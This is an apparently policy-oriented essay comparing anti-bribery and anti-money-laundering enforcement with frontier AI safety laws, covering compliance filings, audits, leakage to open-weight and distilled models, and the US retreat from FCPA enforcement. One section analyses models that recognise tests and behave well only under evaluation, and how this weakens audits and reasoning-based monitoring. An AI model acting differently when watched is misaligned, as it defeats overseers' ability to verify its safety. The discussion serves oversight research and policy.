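Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul. Google complied only partially, because the document came too late to inform anyone's decision to start using the model.

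Some developers have followed their frameworks even when it was to their disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stricter protections that its policy required. But days earlier it had narrowed the security part of that policy to exclude some thefts by insiders. In February 2026 it also weakened its promise to halt training if safety measures fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would help less careful rivals.

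The first dispute under California's SB 53 came the same month. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording had been unclear and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model could not do.

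The companies in these cases were late, rewrote the rule or disagreed about what it meant, and none of the cases is clearly paper compliance. In the strict sense, a company would be complying on paper if it published a framework, ran the tests after it had already decided to release the model, and filed the results. Outsiders could hardly detect this, because they see the published document but not the meeting where the company decided to release the model. It is therefore easier to find broken deadlines in the public record than empty procedures.

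### The first filings and the Illinois audits

Anthropic published the framework SB 53 requires, its Frontier Compliance Framework, two weeks before the law took effect. It covers the main catastrophic risks the law names, as well as sabotage by models, protection of model weights and incident response.

Anthropic kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond the law. That is open and legal, but other companies could use the same arrangement to make their demanding promises in the voluntary document and only easy ones in the compliance framework, which California can enforce. Anyone who wants to know what a company is bound to do will have to read the framework.

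The other filings are harder to judge, because the summaries of risks from internal use are confidential and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised incident summaries in 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government can tell whether the reports describe real problems or repeat standard wording.

From 2028, the Illinois audits should reveal some of what the public cannot see. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological risk before release, an auditor can compare the dates of the test and the release decision, see who read the result, and ask what would have happened if the model had failed. This would expose the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe.

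An audit would not expose a badly designed rule, such as a danger threshold set so high that no model would reach it for years. FATF's assessors can mark a country down for poor results, but the Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework makes anyone safer. The auditor also depends on the developer for its fee, as company auditors do on the companies they audit.

Regulators could use the researchers' method as well as the auditors'. A regulator in Brazil or Nigeria could invent a dozen customers, some with warning signs, and use them to ask every local cloud reseller for access to a powerful model or a large number of chips. Assigning the customers to resellers at random would show whether resellers checked the risky ones more closely, and the test would cost a few salaries. Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* (2022), published by the World Bank, provides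 evidence of this kind on people who lend their names to shell companies.

### When a model recognises the test

The experiments on banks worked because a bank could not tell an invented customer from a real one, but AI models may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, records more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so passing a test proves less.

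Passing every test is weaker evidence of compliance if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 2 per cent of the situations that matter, and an auditor runs 500 tests. If the model cannot recognise any of them, the chance that it passes all 500 is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. If it recognises 90 per cent of them and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 50 can reveal the problem, and the chance that it passes them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The auditor would see 500 passes in either case, so the result alone would not show whether the model had recognised the tests.

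Signs that a model recognises a test do not prove that it changes its behaviour, and developers can look for such a change by making their tests more realistic. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which may mention that a situation looks like a test, but this check is getting weaker too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

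Bank supervision has no real equivalent of this problem. A bank may prepare its files for an examiner, but its past payments remain in its records, and the examiner can choose which ones to inspect. For AI, the nearest substitute for those records is evidence from ordinary use, such as logs and incident reports. Deployers produce much of that evidence, so an auditor in Illinois could learn more about a model from a Nigerian bank's report of a failure than from another round of tests.

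The comparison with AML therefore holds closely for documents. Frontier developers will probably produce frameworks, reports and audits that meet the law's requirements within a few years, but these will be weak evidence of how safe the models are unless inspectors can see decisions as well as files. In middle-income countries, the more likely problem is a lack of capacity. Vietnam requires serious AI incidents to be reported, but the reports could easily go to an office like Vanuatu's one-person unit. The remedy would be staff and training, because penalties would not give the office anyone to read the reports.

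## Misconduct that moves to firms outside the rules

A rule can change the conduct of every firm it binds and still achieve little if other firms take over the business. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, define leakage as a fall in forbidden conduct among those under a regime's jurisdiction, accompanied by a rise among those outside it. Climate policy has the same problem. If one country taxes emissions, its steelmakers may move abroad or lose customers to foreign steelmakers that don't pay the tax.

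### Why an unbound rival bribes more

A firm considering a bribe can compare the bribe's cost with the value of the contract multiplied by the chance that paying wins it. When firms bound by anti-bribery law stop paying, the contract's value stays the same, but the chance of winning it with a bribe rises for other firms because fewer rivals are paying the same official.

In an invented example, a port contract would bring a profit of $10 million, and the official chooses at random among the firms that bribe. A bribe costs $3 million, including the risk of being caught or cheated. Three German firms pay, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning and an expected profit, p × b, of $3.3 million, slightly more than the bribe costs. Several firms from a country outside the OECD Convention also want the contract. If one of them paid too, its chance would be one in four and its expected profit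 only $2.5 million, so it doesn't bribe.

Germany then starts prosecuting, and its three firms stop paying. An outside firm that pays alone is now sure of the $10 million. A second and a third also find it worthwhile to pay, so the official still receives three bribes. If only one outside firm had been in the market, the number of bribes would have fallen from three to one. Leakage therefore depends on how many firms outside the rules compete for the same business.

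The model by Chapman and colleagues adds the decision whether to enter a country. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, firms in the model can enter honestly or pay a bribe that guarantees entry, and profits shrink as more firms arrive. Enforcement keeps some bound firms out, and the higher profits that result attract unbound ones. A bound firm can also hire an unbound local firm to pay the bribe, as the German manufacturer might use its Vietnamese customs broker.

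### What foreign firms in Vietnam admitted

Vietnam is a good place to look for leakage because about 59 per cent of its foreign investors come from countries in the Convention and the rest do not. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky 2017) uses a yearly survey of foreign firms there, with about 10,000 responses from 2010 to 2016.

Firms are reluctant to admit bribery, and those that face prosecution at home have the most reason to hide it. After the OECD's stricter Phase 3 reviews began in 2010, the share of firms from member countries that refused to answer a direct question about bribes rose from 26 to 33 per cent. Part of the fall in bribery that a direct question would have shown would therefore have come from firms becoming less candid.

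The survey instead showed each firm a list of things it might have done to get its registration. Half the firms, chosen at random, saw three harmless items, such as following the instructions on a website. The other half saw the same three plus "paid informal charge to expedite procedures". Each firm reported only how many of the things it had done, so no answer revealed a bribe. Firms with the short list averaged 1.629 and those with the longer list 1.882. The difference, 0.253, means that about 25 per cent of firms had bribed someone to register.

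Before 2010, 30 per cent of firms from member countries had paid bribes, against 21 per cent of firms from non-member countries. Among firms that registered later, the member share was eight points lower, while the non-member share had risen to nearly 27 per cent. The fall came from firms whose home governments had investigated or punished at least one foreign briber. Firms from member countries that had done neither, which at the time included Japan and South Korea, bribed about as often as before.

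Jensen and Malesky had not predicted the rise in bribery among non-member firms, and they used those firms to estimate what member firms would have done without the Convention. Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization in 2007 and foreign investment was growing fast, so bribery may have been rising among all firms. If so, the Convention prevented a good deal of bribery and displaced none. If bribery instead moved from member to non-member firms, the Convention caused some of the bribery it was supposed to reduce. In a later article for general readers, Jensen and Malesky raised another possibility, that officials demanded more from non-member firms to replace lost income.

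According to the Duke summary, the rise was large enough to offset the reduction. The survey's simple percentages suggest that the offset was only partial. If 59 per cent of firms came from member countries both before and after 2010, the share of all foreign firms paying bribes would have fallen from about 26 to 24 per cent. But Chapman and colleagues found that the mix changed, with investment from countries that enforced the Convention falling relative to investment from elsewhere.

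They also found that firms from enforcing countries were more likely to bribe through local subcontractors. The list question could not detect this, because "hired a local consulting/law firm" was one of the harmless items shown to both halves of the sample. Some of the measured fall in bribery may therefore be bribery that firms had shifted to subcontractors.

### The worldwide test

Vietnam is only one country, and firms bound by the rules compete hard there with firms that are not. Crippa and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 195 countries from 2000 to 2019. Of the 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery in their main table, they used the 658 that first came to light outside the briber's home country.

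Crippa and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among firms not bound by the rule from the change among firms that are. Suppose cases involving German firms fall from five to three a year while cases involving firms from a non-member country rise from one to two. The result is −2 − 1 = −3, although cases involving German firms fell by only two. Leakage violates the method's usual assumption that the rule does not affect the comparison group. They therefore treat the result as a change in the gap between the two groups, which reflects both compliance and leakage.

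Countries entered Phase 3 in different years, so the study used six newer versions of the method, which avoid the faulty comparisons that distorted research on FATF's lists. Six years after a country entered Phase 3, the gap between bound and unbound firms had moved by about one case a year, or 135 per cent of the average of 0.74 cases before entry. Bribery by bound firms cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so part of the shift must be a rise among unbound firms.

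To separate the two effects, the researchers measured how strongly bound firms compete with unbound ones in each foreign market. They rated competition higher when two countries export similar goods and the unbound country supplies a large share of the market's imports. In the Philippines, for example, an Italian exporter faces more competition from China than from Germany. Where competition is weak, unbound firms have little to gain when bound firms stop bribing, so the researchers treated the whole change there as compliance. They assumed compliance is the same everywhere and counted any further change in markets with stronger competition as leakage.

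| Competition from unbound firms | Change in the gap | Compliance by bound firms | Rise among unbound firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.0007 | −0.0007 | None, by assumption |
| Middle third | −0.0010 | −0.0007 | +0.0003 |
| Highest third | −0.0020 | −0.0007 | +0.0013 |

The figures are cases per year for each pair of a home country and a foreign country. They are small because most pairs have no recorded case, and the average was 0.0007. Where competition was strongest, cases rose among firms outside the rules by almost twice as much as they fell among firms bound by them.

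That split depends on the assumption that compliance is equal everywhere. Bound firms may have paid more bribes in competitive markets to begin with, and so had more to give up there, in which case the table overstates leakage. The study also includes only cases that somebody exposed. Its data for 2010 to 2019 include just 12 cases involving Chinese firms that first surfaced outside China, few for such a large exporter. If investigators usually miss bribes by unbound firms, leakage is larger than it looks. But if they got better at finding those bribes after 2010, some of the rise is due to better detection.

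Another problem is that countries that joined the Convention may have been turning against bribery anyway. Crippa and colleagues answer that the gap showed no trend before countries entered Phase 3, and that entering Phase 2, which tested enforcement less severely, had no visible effect. They got similar results when they compared countries in Phase 3 only with members still waiting to enter it, but that comparison covers just 40 countries, and they call it suggestive.

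The Vietnamese and worldwide studies support each other because they measure bribery so differently, one through firms' own answers and the other through exposed cases. It is fairly safe to conclude that firms bound by the rules bribed less and that some bribery moved to their rivals, but the size of the shift is much less certain.

### Open-weight models and the shrinking lead

The closest AI counterpart to a firm not bound by the rules is a developer outside the jurisdictions that pass AI safety laws, especially one that publishes its model's weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. China requires security assessments of public AI services, but these focus largely on content. The EU can fine developers that offer models in Europe and ignore its systemic-risk duties, but it cannot disable copies people have already downloaded.

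How much leakage matters depends on how closely such models can replace the ones the rules bind. The research group Epoch AI tracks this in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

| Evaluator | What it compared | How far open weights trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
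| Epoch AI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |

AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so open models have been catching up in that area. They have not been catching up on Epoch AI's general measure, where the lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will not keep up with closed ones in every area. In its full assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

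Open models that trail the frontier by a few months still have serious abilities. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop such attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Safeguards on open weights are weak protection anyway, because users can remove them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

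The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Washington's voluntary framework leaves out open models. It also gives the case for openness. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

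### Copying a bound developer's work

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives developers outside the rules a further advantage. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

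Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and it still requires computing power. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

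If an American company must test its model, publish a framework and report incidents, another company can acquire some of the model's skills by training on its answers, a process called distillation, without inheriting any of those obligations. The new model may also need less computing power, which could keep it below the thresholds in the laws. By contrast, a German firm that stops bribing gives its rivals a better chance at a contract, but doesn't give them the skills to carry it out.

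Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). A company bound by American law can therefore sell a product based on a model whose maker is not bound by that law.

### Whether safety duties are causing the shift

Most of this is not yet leakage in the strict sense, because the rules did not cause the shift. Chinese developers were already publishing strong models before California's law took effect in January 2026, and they had commercial reasons to do so. Complying with the state laws is mostly paperwork and costs very little compared with training a model, so few customers have probably switched to an open model because of them. A rule that delayed releases for months or made closed models refuse more requests would give customers a much stronger reason to switch.

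There seem to be no good figures on which models deployers in middle-income countries use. The Nigerian bank might find an open-weight model cheaper or prefer to keep its customers' data at home, but neither possibility is evidence of what Nigerian banks do. A survey like Vietnam's could fill the gap. Regulators could ask firms each year which model they use and why, and compare the answers before and after a new safety rule takes effect. They would have little need for the list technique, since using an open model is legal.

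### One contract, or unlimited copies

A bribe wins one contract, so the number of contracts limits how much bribery can move to firms outside the rules. But a published AI model can be copied without limit, so if nine of ten developers withhold a model that can help make a pathogen and the tenth publishes one, anyone can get it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier, so the cost of running a copy limits its spread only briefly.

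This strengthens the case for wider coverage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten developers has a 20 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model if no rule binds it. A safety rule binds eight of them and cuts each one's chance to 4 per cent. For simplicity, assume that the ten decide independently.

| Policy | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| Rule binds eight developers | 54% |
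| Stricter rule halves the risk from those eight | 46% |
| Perfect rule removes the risk from those eight | 36% |
| Original rule binds all ten | 34% |
| Weaker rule binds all ten, at a 10% chance each | 65% |

Extending the original rule to the last two developers does slightly more than making it perfect for the eight. But in this example, if the two join only after negotiators weaken the rule for everyone, the result is worse than leaving them out unless the weaker rule still keeps each developer's chance below about 7 per cent.

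Crippa and colleagues similarly conclude that reducing bribery requires more countries to join the Convention and all of them to enforce it seriously. The Vietnamese results show why both are needed, since firms from members that did not enforce the Convention did not bribe less. Likewise, if China signed an AI agreement, it would help little unless a Chinese authority checked models before developers published them.

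Wider coverage does little to reduce some risks. In the months before open models catch up, only the leading developers have a new ability, and most of them are already subject to American state laws. Stricter duties on those companies can give software makers time to fix weaknesses and governments time to prepare. Strictness also matters more than coverage for risks inside a company, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a model escaping its developer's control during internal use. Precautions against these risks still help even if a rival elsewhere is careless.

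Middle-income countries have few AI developers to regulate, so they can do more about leakage through their rules for deployers. If Nigeria's central bank set conditions for the AI models that banks use, it could apply them to downloaded models as well as rented ones. Banks that switched to open-weight models would then still have to meet the conditions.

As with bribery, strict safety duties on developers in a few countries would probably shift some use to models outside the rules, especially where those models are good substitutes. The danger is greater than with bribery because rules on closed models cannot contain a dangerous ability once it is in a published model, whereas a country that starts enforcing bribery law late can still prevent the next bribe.

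## When the main enforcer steps back

The United States passed the first law against bribing foreign officials, pushed other rich countries into a treaty, and then brought most of the cases. *Towards Truly Global Anticorruption Enforcement* (Kozlov, 2026) counts 320 American enforcement actions between 1977 and 2023. Britain, France and Switzerland together brought 71, the rest of the OECD about 75, and countries outside it almost none. In February 2025 the American government suspended enforcement for four months, and has since resumed it on a smaller scale. The retreat tests how far a rule that has spread to 46 countries still depends on the United States.

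### The order and the new guidelines

President Trump signed the order to pause enforcement on 10 February 2025. He told reporters that the FCPA "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster", as quoted in the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. The White House argued that the law forbids American companies to do what their foreign competitors commonly do. The same complaint led Congress to ask for a treaty in 1988, but it had less force in 2025 because German and Japanese companies were now under the same prohibition, though China and India had still not joined the OECD Convention.

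The order froze investigations and cases while the Attorney General reviewed them and prepared new guidelines. The *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) from Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, reports that prosecutors stopped communicating until June, when they called to say whether each investigation would continue but gave no detailed reasons.

Under the guidelines of 9 June 2025, prosecutors should consider whether the bribery is linked to a drug cartel or other international crime group, whether it made an identifiable American competitor lose business, whether it threatens national security, and whether there are strong signs that particular people acted corruptly. No single factor is decisive. The head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division said prosecutors should leave corruption that does not affect American interests to other countries. The settlement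 with the Guatemalan phone company Comcel fitted the new policy because drug money had paid for some of its bribes.

Other cases ended, including one against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, whom prosecutors had charged over an alleged $2 million payment to an Indian official for building permits. The Justice Department reviewed the case under the order and told the court it would go to trial, but a newly appointed acting US attorney in New Jersey dropped it in April 2025.

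In May 2026 the department asked a court to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani and others over an alleged $250 million in bribes for solar contracts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), the department's reasons included that the alleged conduct did not affect American companies or national security and that India had investigated it. The judge found the department's initial explanation inadequate and asked for more. The department said that a possible $10 billion investment in the United States, which Adani's lawyers had raised in talks, played no part in its decision.

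The department's reasoning reverses the original purpose of the FCPA. Congress made foreign bribery a crime under U.S. law partly because foreign governments often fail to prosecute the bribery of their own officials. If American prosecutors defer to those governments, many cases will go unprosecuted.

The department also released five companies early from settlements or from outside monitoring. It released the commodities trader Glencore from monitoring 15 months early and the chemicals company Albemarle from its settlement 17 months early. An official said the department had turned down far more such requests than it had granted.

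### How far enforcement fell

WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counts actions by the Justice Department and the SEC separately, including related charges such as money laundering.

| Actions brought | Yearly average, 2017–2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, against individuals | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Justice Department, against companies | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| SEC, against either | 14 | 10 | 0 |

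Penalties from company settlements fell from $1.58 billion in 2024 to $118 million in 2025, when they all came from Comcel. This slightly exaggerates the drop because one commodities trader, Gunvor, accounted for $661 million of the 2024 total.

The Justice Department also brought two company cases in 2015. Enforcement was already falling before the pause. On Gibson Dunn's narrower count, the two agencies brought 126 actions in President Obama's second term, 164 in Trump's first and 96 in President Biden's. Anyone forecasting from Trump's first term would have expected enforcement to rise.

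The change at the SEC is harder to explain as an ordinary dip. Its last year without a case was 1999, according to Jaeger of Compliance Week. The head of its FCPA unit retired in April 2025 without a successor, and the unit has disappeared from the agency's directory. The Justice Department kept its unit, but with about a dozen prosecutors, less than half as many as a year earlier. *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (Miller & Chevalier, 2026) reports that three more prosecutors announced in June 2026 that they were leaving, though the department advertised for replacements that month.

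### Cases at the end of 2026

Enforcement continued at a low level in 2026. In February a jury convicted Charles Hobson, a former coal executive, of bribing Egyptian officials. In July Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, agreed with prosecutors to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance programme (Appel 2026, *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*). By mid-July the SEC had brought no new FCPA cases that year.

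Two more defendants pleaded guilty in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance firm BizJet, admitted conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. Prosecutors had announced charges against him in 2013, but police caught him in Panama only in May 2026. Charles Finkel, who had worked for the Brazilian subsidiary of a Swiss security printer, admitted his part in a scheme to pay a Brazilian tax official more than $14 million. The complaint against him dates from 2022. These pleas show that prosecutors are finishing old cases, but give little evidence of how many new ones they are starting.

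The case announced on 16 November involves more recent conduct and is the first under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023. The act makes it a crime for a foreign official to demand or take a bribe, which the FCPA does not cover. Prosecutors allege that Honduras's former consul general in Atlanta took cash from a Tennessee company between 2023 and 2026 in return for consular appointments for its clients. The company charged each client about $300, including the bribe.

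WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) notes that prosecutors have not publicly charged the company. They may do so later, the company may have cooperated, or the payments may count as the small "facilitation payments" that the FCPA permits. Because the official was in Atlanta, the case does not test whether prosecutors can reach officials who stay in their own countries. If prosecutors charged officials but not the companies that pay them, a multinational would have little reason to check on its Vietnamese customs broker.

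### How other governments reacted

The United States explained the order to the OECD's Working Group on Bribery in March 2025. According to the OECD record of the meeting, other parties raised concerns about what the order meant for the Convention, and the group asked the Americans to report back in June, which is one of the mildest steps it can take. The concerns had a legal basis in Article 5 of the Convention, which says that "consideration of national economic interest" must not influence bribery investigations. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) contrasts this rule with the new guidelines, which tell prosecutors to weigh harm to American competitors.

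On 20 March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint taskforce of prosecutors. The director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major bribery cases, said the taskforce was "in no way a reaction" to the American pause, though the timing suggested otherwise. In October the three agencies warned the public to expect results only in the medium or long term.

Kozlov argues that Europe cannot take America's place. An FCPA investigation costs an estimated $1.5 million a month, so the extra £9.3 million the British government gave the Serious Fraud Office to tackle corruption would pay for about eight months of one investigation. Companies bear much of the cost by investigating themselves to earn lighter American penalties, but European agencies have less leverage to make them do this. British law also reaches fewer foreign subsidiaries than American law, and European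 prosecutors cannot rely on dollar payments and New York listings to gain jurisdiction over foreign companies.

Some European governments have nonetheless strengthened their laws. According to the International Bar Association's *EU steps forward in fight against corruption*, an EU directive that took effect in June 2026 sets common definitions of corruption offences and minimum levels for the maximum penalties, and member states have two years to bring their laws into line. A German bill would raise the maximum fine on a company whose manager deliberately commits an offence from €10 million to €40 million. In May 2026 the UK's Serious Fraud Office reached its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years, in which the defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay about £15 million over contracts in Algeria and Oman. The investigation had lasted some eight years.

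Passing anti-corruption laws has been easier than enforcing them. Transparency International's *Anti-corruption gaps are leaving democracy in Europe exposed* (2026) found that too many European countries fail to enforce theirs and that several are rapidly backsliding.

Outside Europe, Australian authorities resolved a long-running foreign bribery investigation in October 2026, and Brazil settled with Koenig & Bauer Banknote Solutions, a Swiss maker of security-printing technology. The company agreed to pay R$69.2 million over improper payments to Brazilian officials between 2008 and 2011. Brazil had jurisdiction without American help because the bribed officials were its own. But the Brazilian case grew out of work done before the pause, since the company had disclosed related conduct to the Swiss authorities and settled with them in 2017.

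The United States also still presses other governments about corruption. In July 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports from Brazil, giving weak anti-corruption enforcement as one of its reasons. Brazil has a poor record on several of the Working Group's recommendations. But a demand for stricter enforcement is less persuasive from a government that has cut its own, and Brazilian officials could easily see it as a pretext in a trade dispute.

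### Whether companies cut their compliance programmes

Nobody seems to have published good evidence on how companies responded to the pause. While it was in effect, Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, quoted Matthew Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, who expected companies to reassess where they spent compliance money but to keep investigating internal complaints. His view is an informed opinion, not data on what companies did.

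Christensen and his co-authors found that companies investigated takeover targets for longer after American enforcement rose around 2005. The same method could show whether investigations have become shorter since February 2025. Even a clear fall might have causes other than weaker enforcement, such as a change in the kinds of companies being bought.

Companies also have a legal reason not to cut compliance yet. Proskauer, another law firm, notes that prosecutors have five years to bring FCPA charges, and up to three more if they need evidence from abroad. If a company paid a bribe in March 2025, they could therefore charge it until March 2030, and perhaps until 2033, well after a new president takes office in January 2029. A Senate bill introduced in March 2026 would extend the period to ten years. The risk of later prosecution might be enough to make a cautious company keep its programme,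 though a manager who expects to have left by 2029 might not care.

Bribery itself will take longer to measure. Comcel's bribes began in 2012 and led to a settlement in 2025. If bribes paid during the pause take as long to come to light, the first useful counts will be available in the 2030s.

### What lasts without American prosecutors

The American campaign left other countries with several things, and they do not all depend on it to the same degree.

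| What the campaign left behind | What it needs to survive | How it could decay |
|---|---|---|
| National statutes, such as Brazil's Clean Company Act | Nothing, unless a legislature repeals them | Prosecutors stop using them |
| Trained investigators and prosecutors | Money from their own governments | They leave, as in Washington |
| Anti-bribery clauses in contracts | Standard templates, and other countries' laws | Clients keep the clause but stop inspecting the supplier's books |
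| Evidence shared by American investigators | New American investigations | Foreign cases become slower and rarer |
| Fear of prosecution | Recent cases against similar companies | Companies notice that nobody is being punished |

The Vietnamese customs broker will probably still sign its anti-bribery certificate every year. Removing the clause that requires it would take the client's lawyers some effort, and British or German law may give them reason to keep it. Sending an auditor to check the broker's invoices costs money each time, so a client that feels safer is likely to cut audits first.

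The older evidence suggests that prosecution matters more than the statute. In Jensen and Malesky's survey of foreign firms in Vietnam, bribery fell only among firms whose home governments had investigated or punished someone. If American enforcement stays low and Europe does not make up the difference, the treaty's members will probably keep their laws while more of their companies go back to paying bribes.

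This is still a forecast. The pause lasted four months, prosecutors have won convictions since, and a later administration could rebuild the unit, although replacing experienced prosecutors takes years.

### Who now pushes AI safety duties

No country plays the role for frontier AI duties that the United States played for anti-bribery rules in the 1990s. California, New York, Illinois and the EU wrote the main laws. South Korea has added its own, but promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. Britain is seeking support for its "Manchester Compact". The American federal government offers developers a voluntary testing scheme and has tried to restrain the states.

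In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to threaten states with the loss of some broadband funding and to draft a federal law that would override the states' laws.

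An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can set one aside, and states kept enacting them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its law the following July. Congress could still replace all three state laws with one statute. A statute that made testing compulsory, as Demis Hassabis has proposed for a later stage, could be stricter than the laws it replaced. If testing stayed voluntary, the main American duties would disappear at once.

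The EU has softened its AI Act, but mostly outside the duties on the most capable models, which keep their original timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Middle-income countries copied the rules that the EU has postponed. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, 21 months before the EU will apply most of its own high-risk rules. Vietnamese officials therefore have to work out how to check high-risk systems before there is any European practice to learn from. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, which has not yet passed its bill, can cite the EU's delay if it wants to wait. The delay does not repeal Vietnam's law, just as the American pause did not repeal Brazil's Clean Company Act.

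### A much earlier retreat

Anti-bribery rules had decades to become established before the United States stepped back. Twenty years passed between the FCPA and the OECD Convention, and American officials spent about half of that time lobbying for a treaty, as Congress had instructed. More than a decade of heavy enforcement followed. By 2025 dozens of countries had anti-bribery statutes, as well as prosecutors and companies used to the rules.

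California's frontier law has been in force for 11 months, and the EU's enforcement powers have existed for four months. No treaty commits other countries to similar duties. In this respect AI safety is about where anti-bribery was in 1978. If Congress had repealed the FCPA a few years later, American companies would have had no one-sided burden to complain about, and there would probably have been no anti-bribery treaty.

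One advantage of AI safety duties is that several governments impose them. If the US federal government overrode state laws, developers would still owe the EU risk assessments and incident reports for models they sell there, and the state laws would remain if the EU softened its rules. But nearly all the developers bound by both sets of laws are American, so the EU would have to enforce its rules against companies whose own government might object.

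The states also cannot do what the United States did at the OECD, because the Constitution bars them from making treaties. They do not control chip exports either. California can regulate the developers within its reach, but it cannot offer Brazil a treaty or threaten Malaysia's supply of chips. The federal government can do both, but it has not yet used its control over chip exports to spread safety duties.

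The anti-bribery record is therefore too optimistic a guide to what would happen if the main sponsors of AI safety obligations withdrew now. In middle-income countries, general AI statutes would probably survive, including Vietnam's and its duty to report serious incidents. But those countries have almost no duties on frontier models to keep.

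## Differences in who is regulated, what can go wrong and how fast

Using the record of anti-bribery and AML rules to predict AI safety duties assumes that both sets of rules bind similar firms, prevent similar harm, draw on similar agreement among experts, and have similar time to spread. Frontier AI differs on all four points, though some of the differences make the task easier.

### A few developers, mostly in two countries

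Nearly every country has banks, and a launderer can use any of them. A country with weak checks therefore endangers the others, so FATF had good reason to try to enrol every country.

Far fewer countries have frontier AI developers to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reproduces a count of the "notable" AI models of 2024, of which the United States produced 64.5 per cent and China 24.2 per cent. The count is broad, since a model can qualify by costing more than $1 million to train. The leading models cost hundreds of millions, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so frontier developers are probably even more concentrated.

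A government that hosts such developers can therefore do a lot alone. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. Customers in Lagos and Hanoi benefited from these checks without their governments adopting anything.

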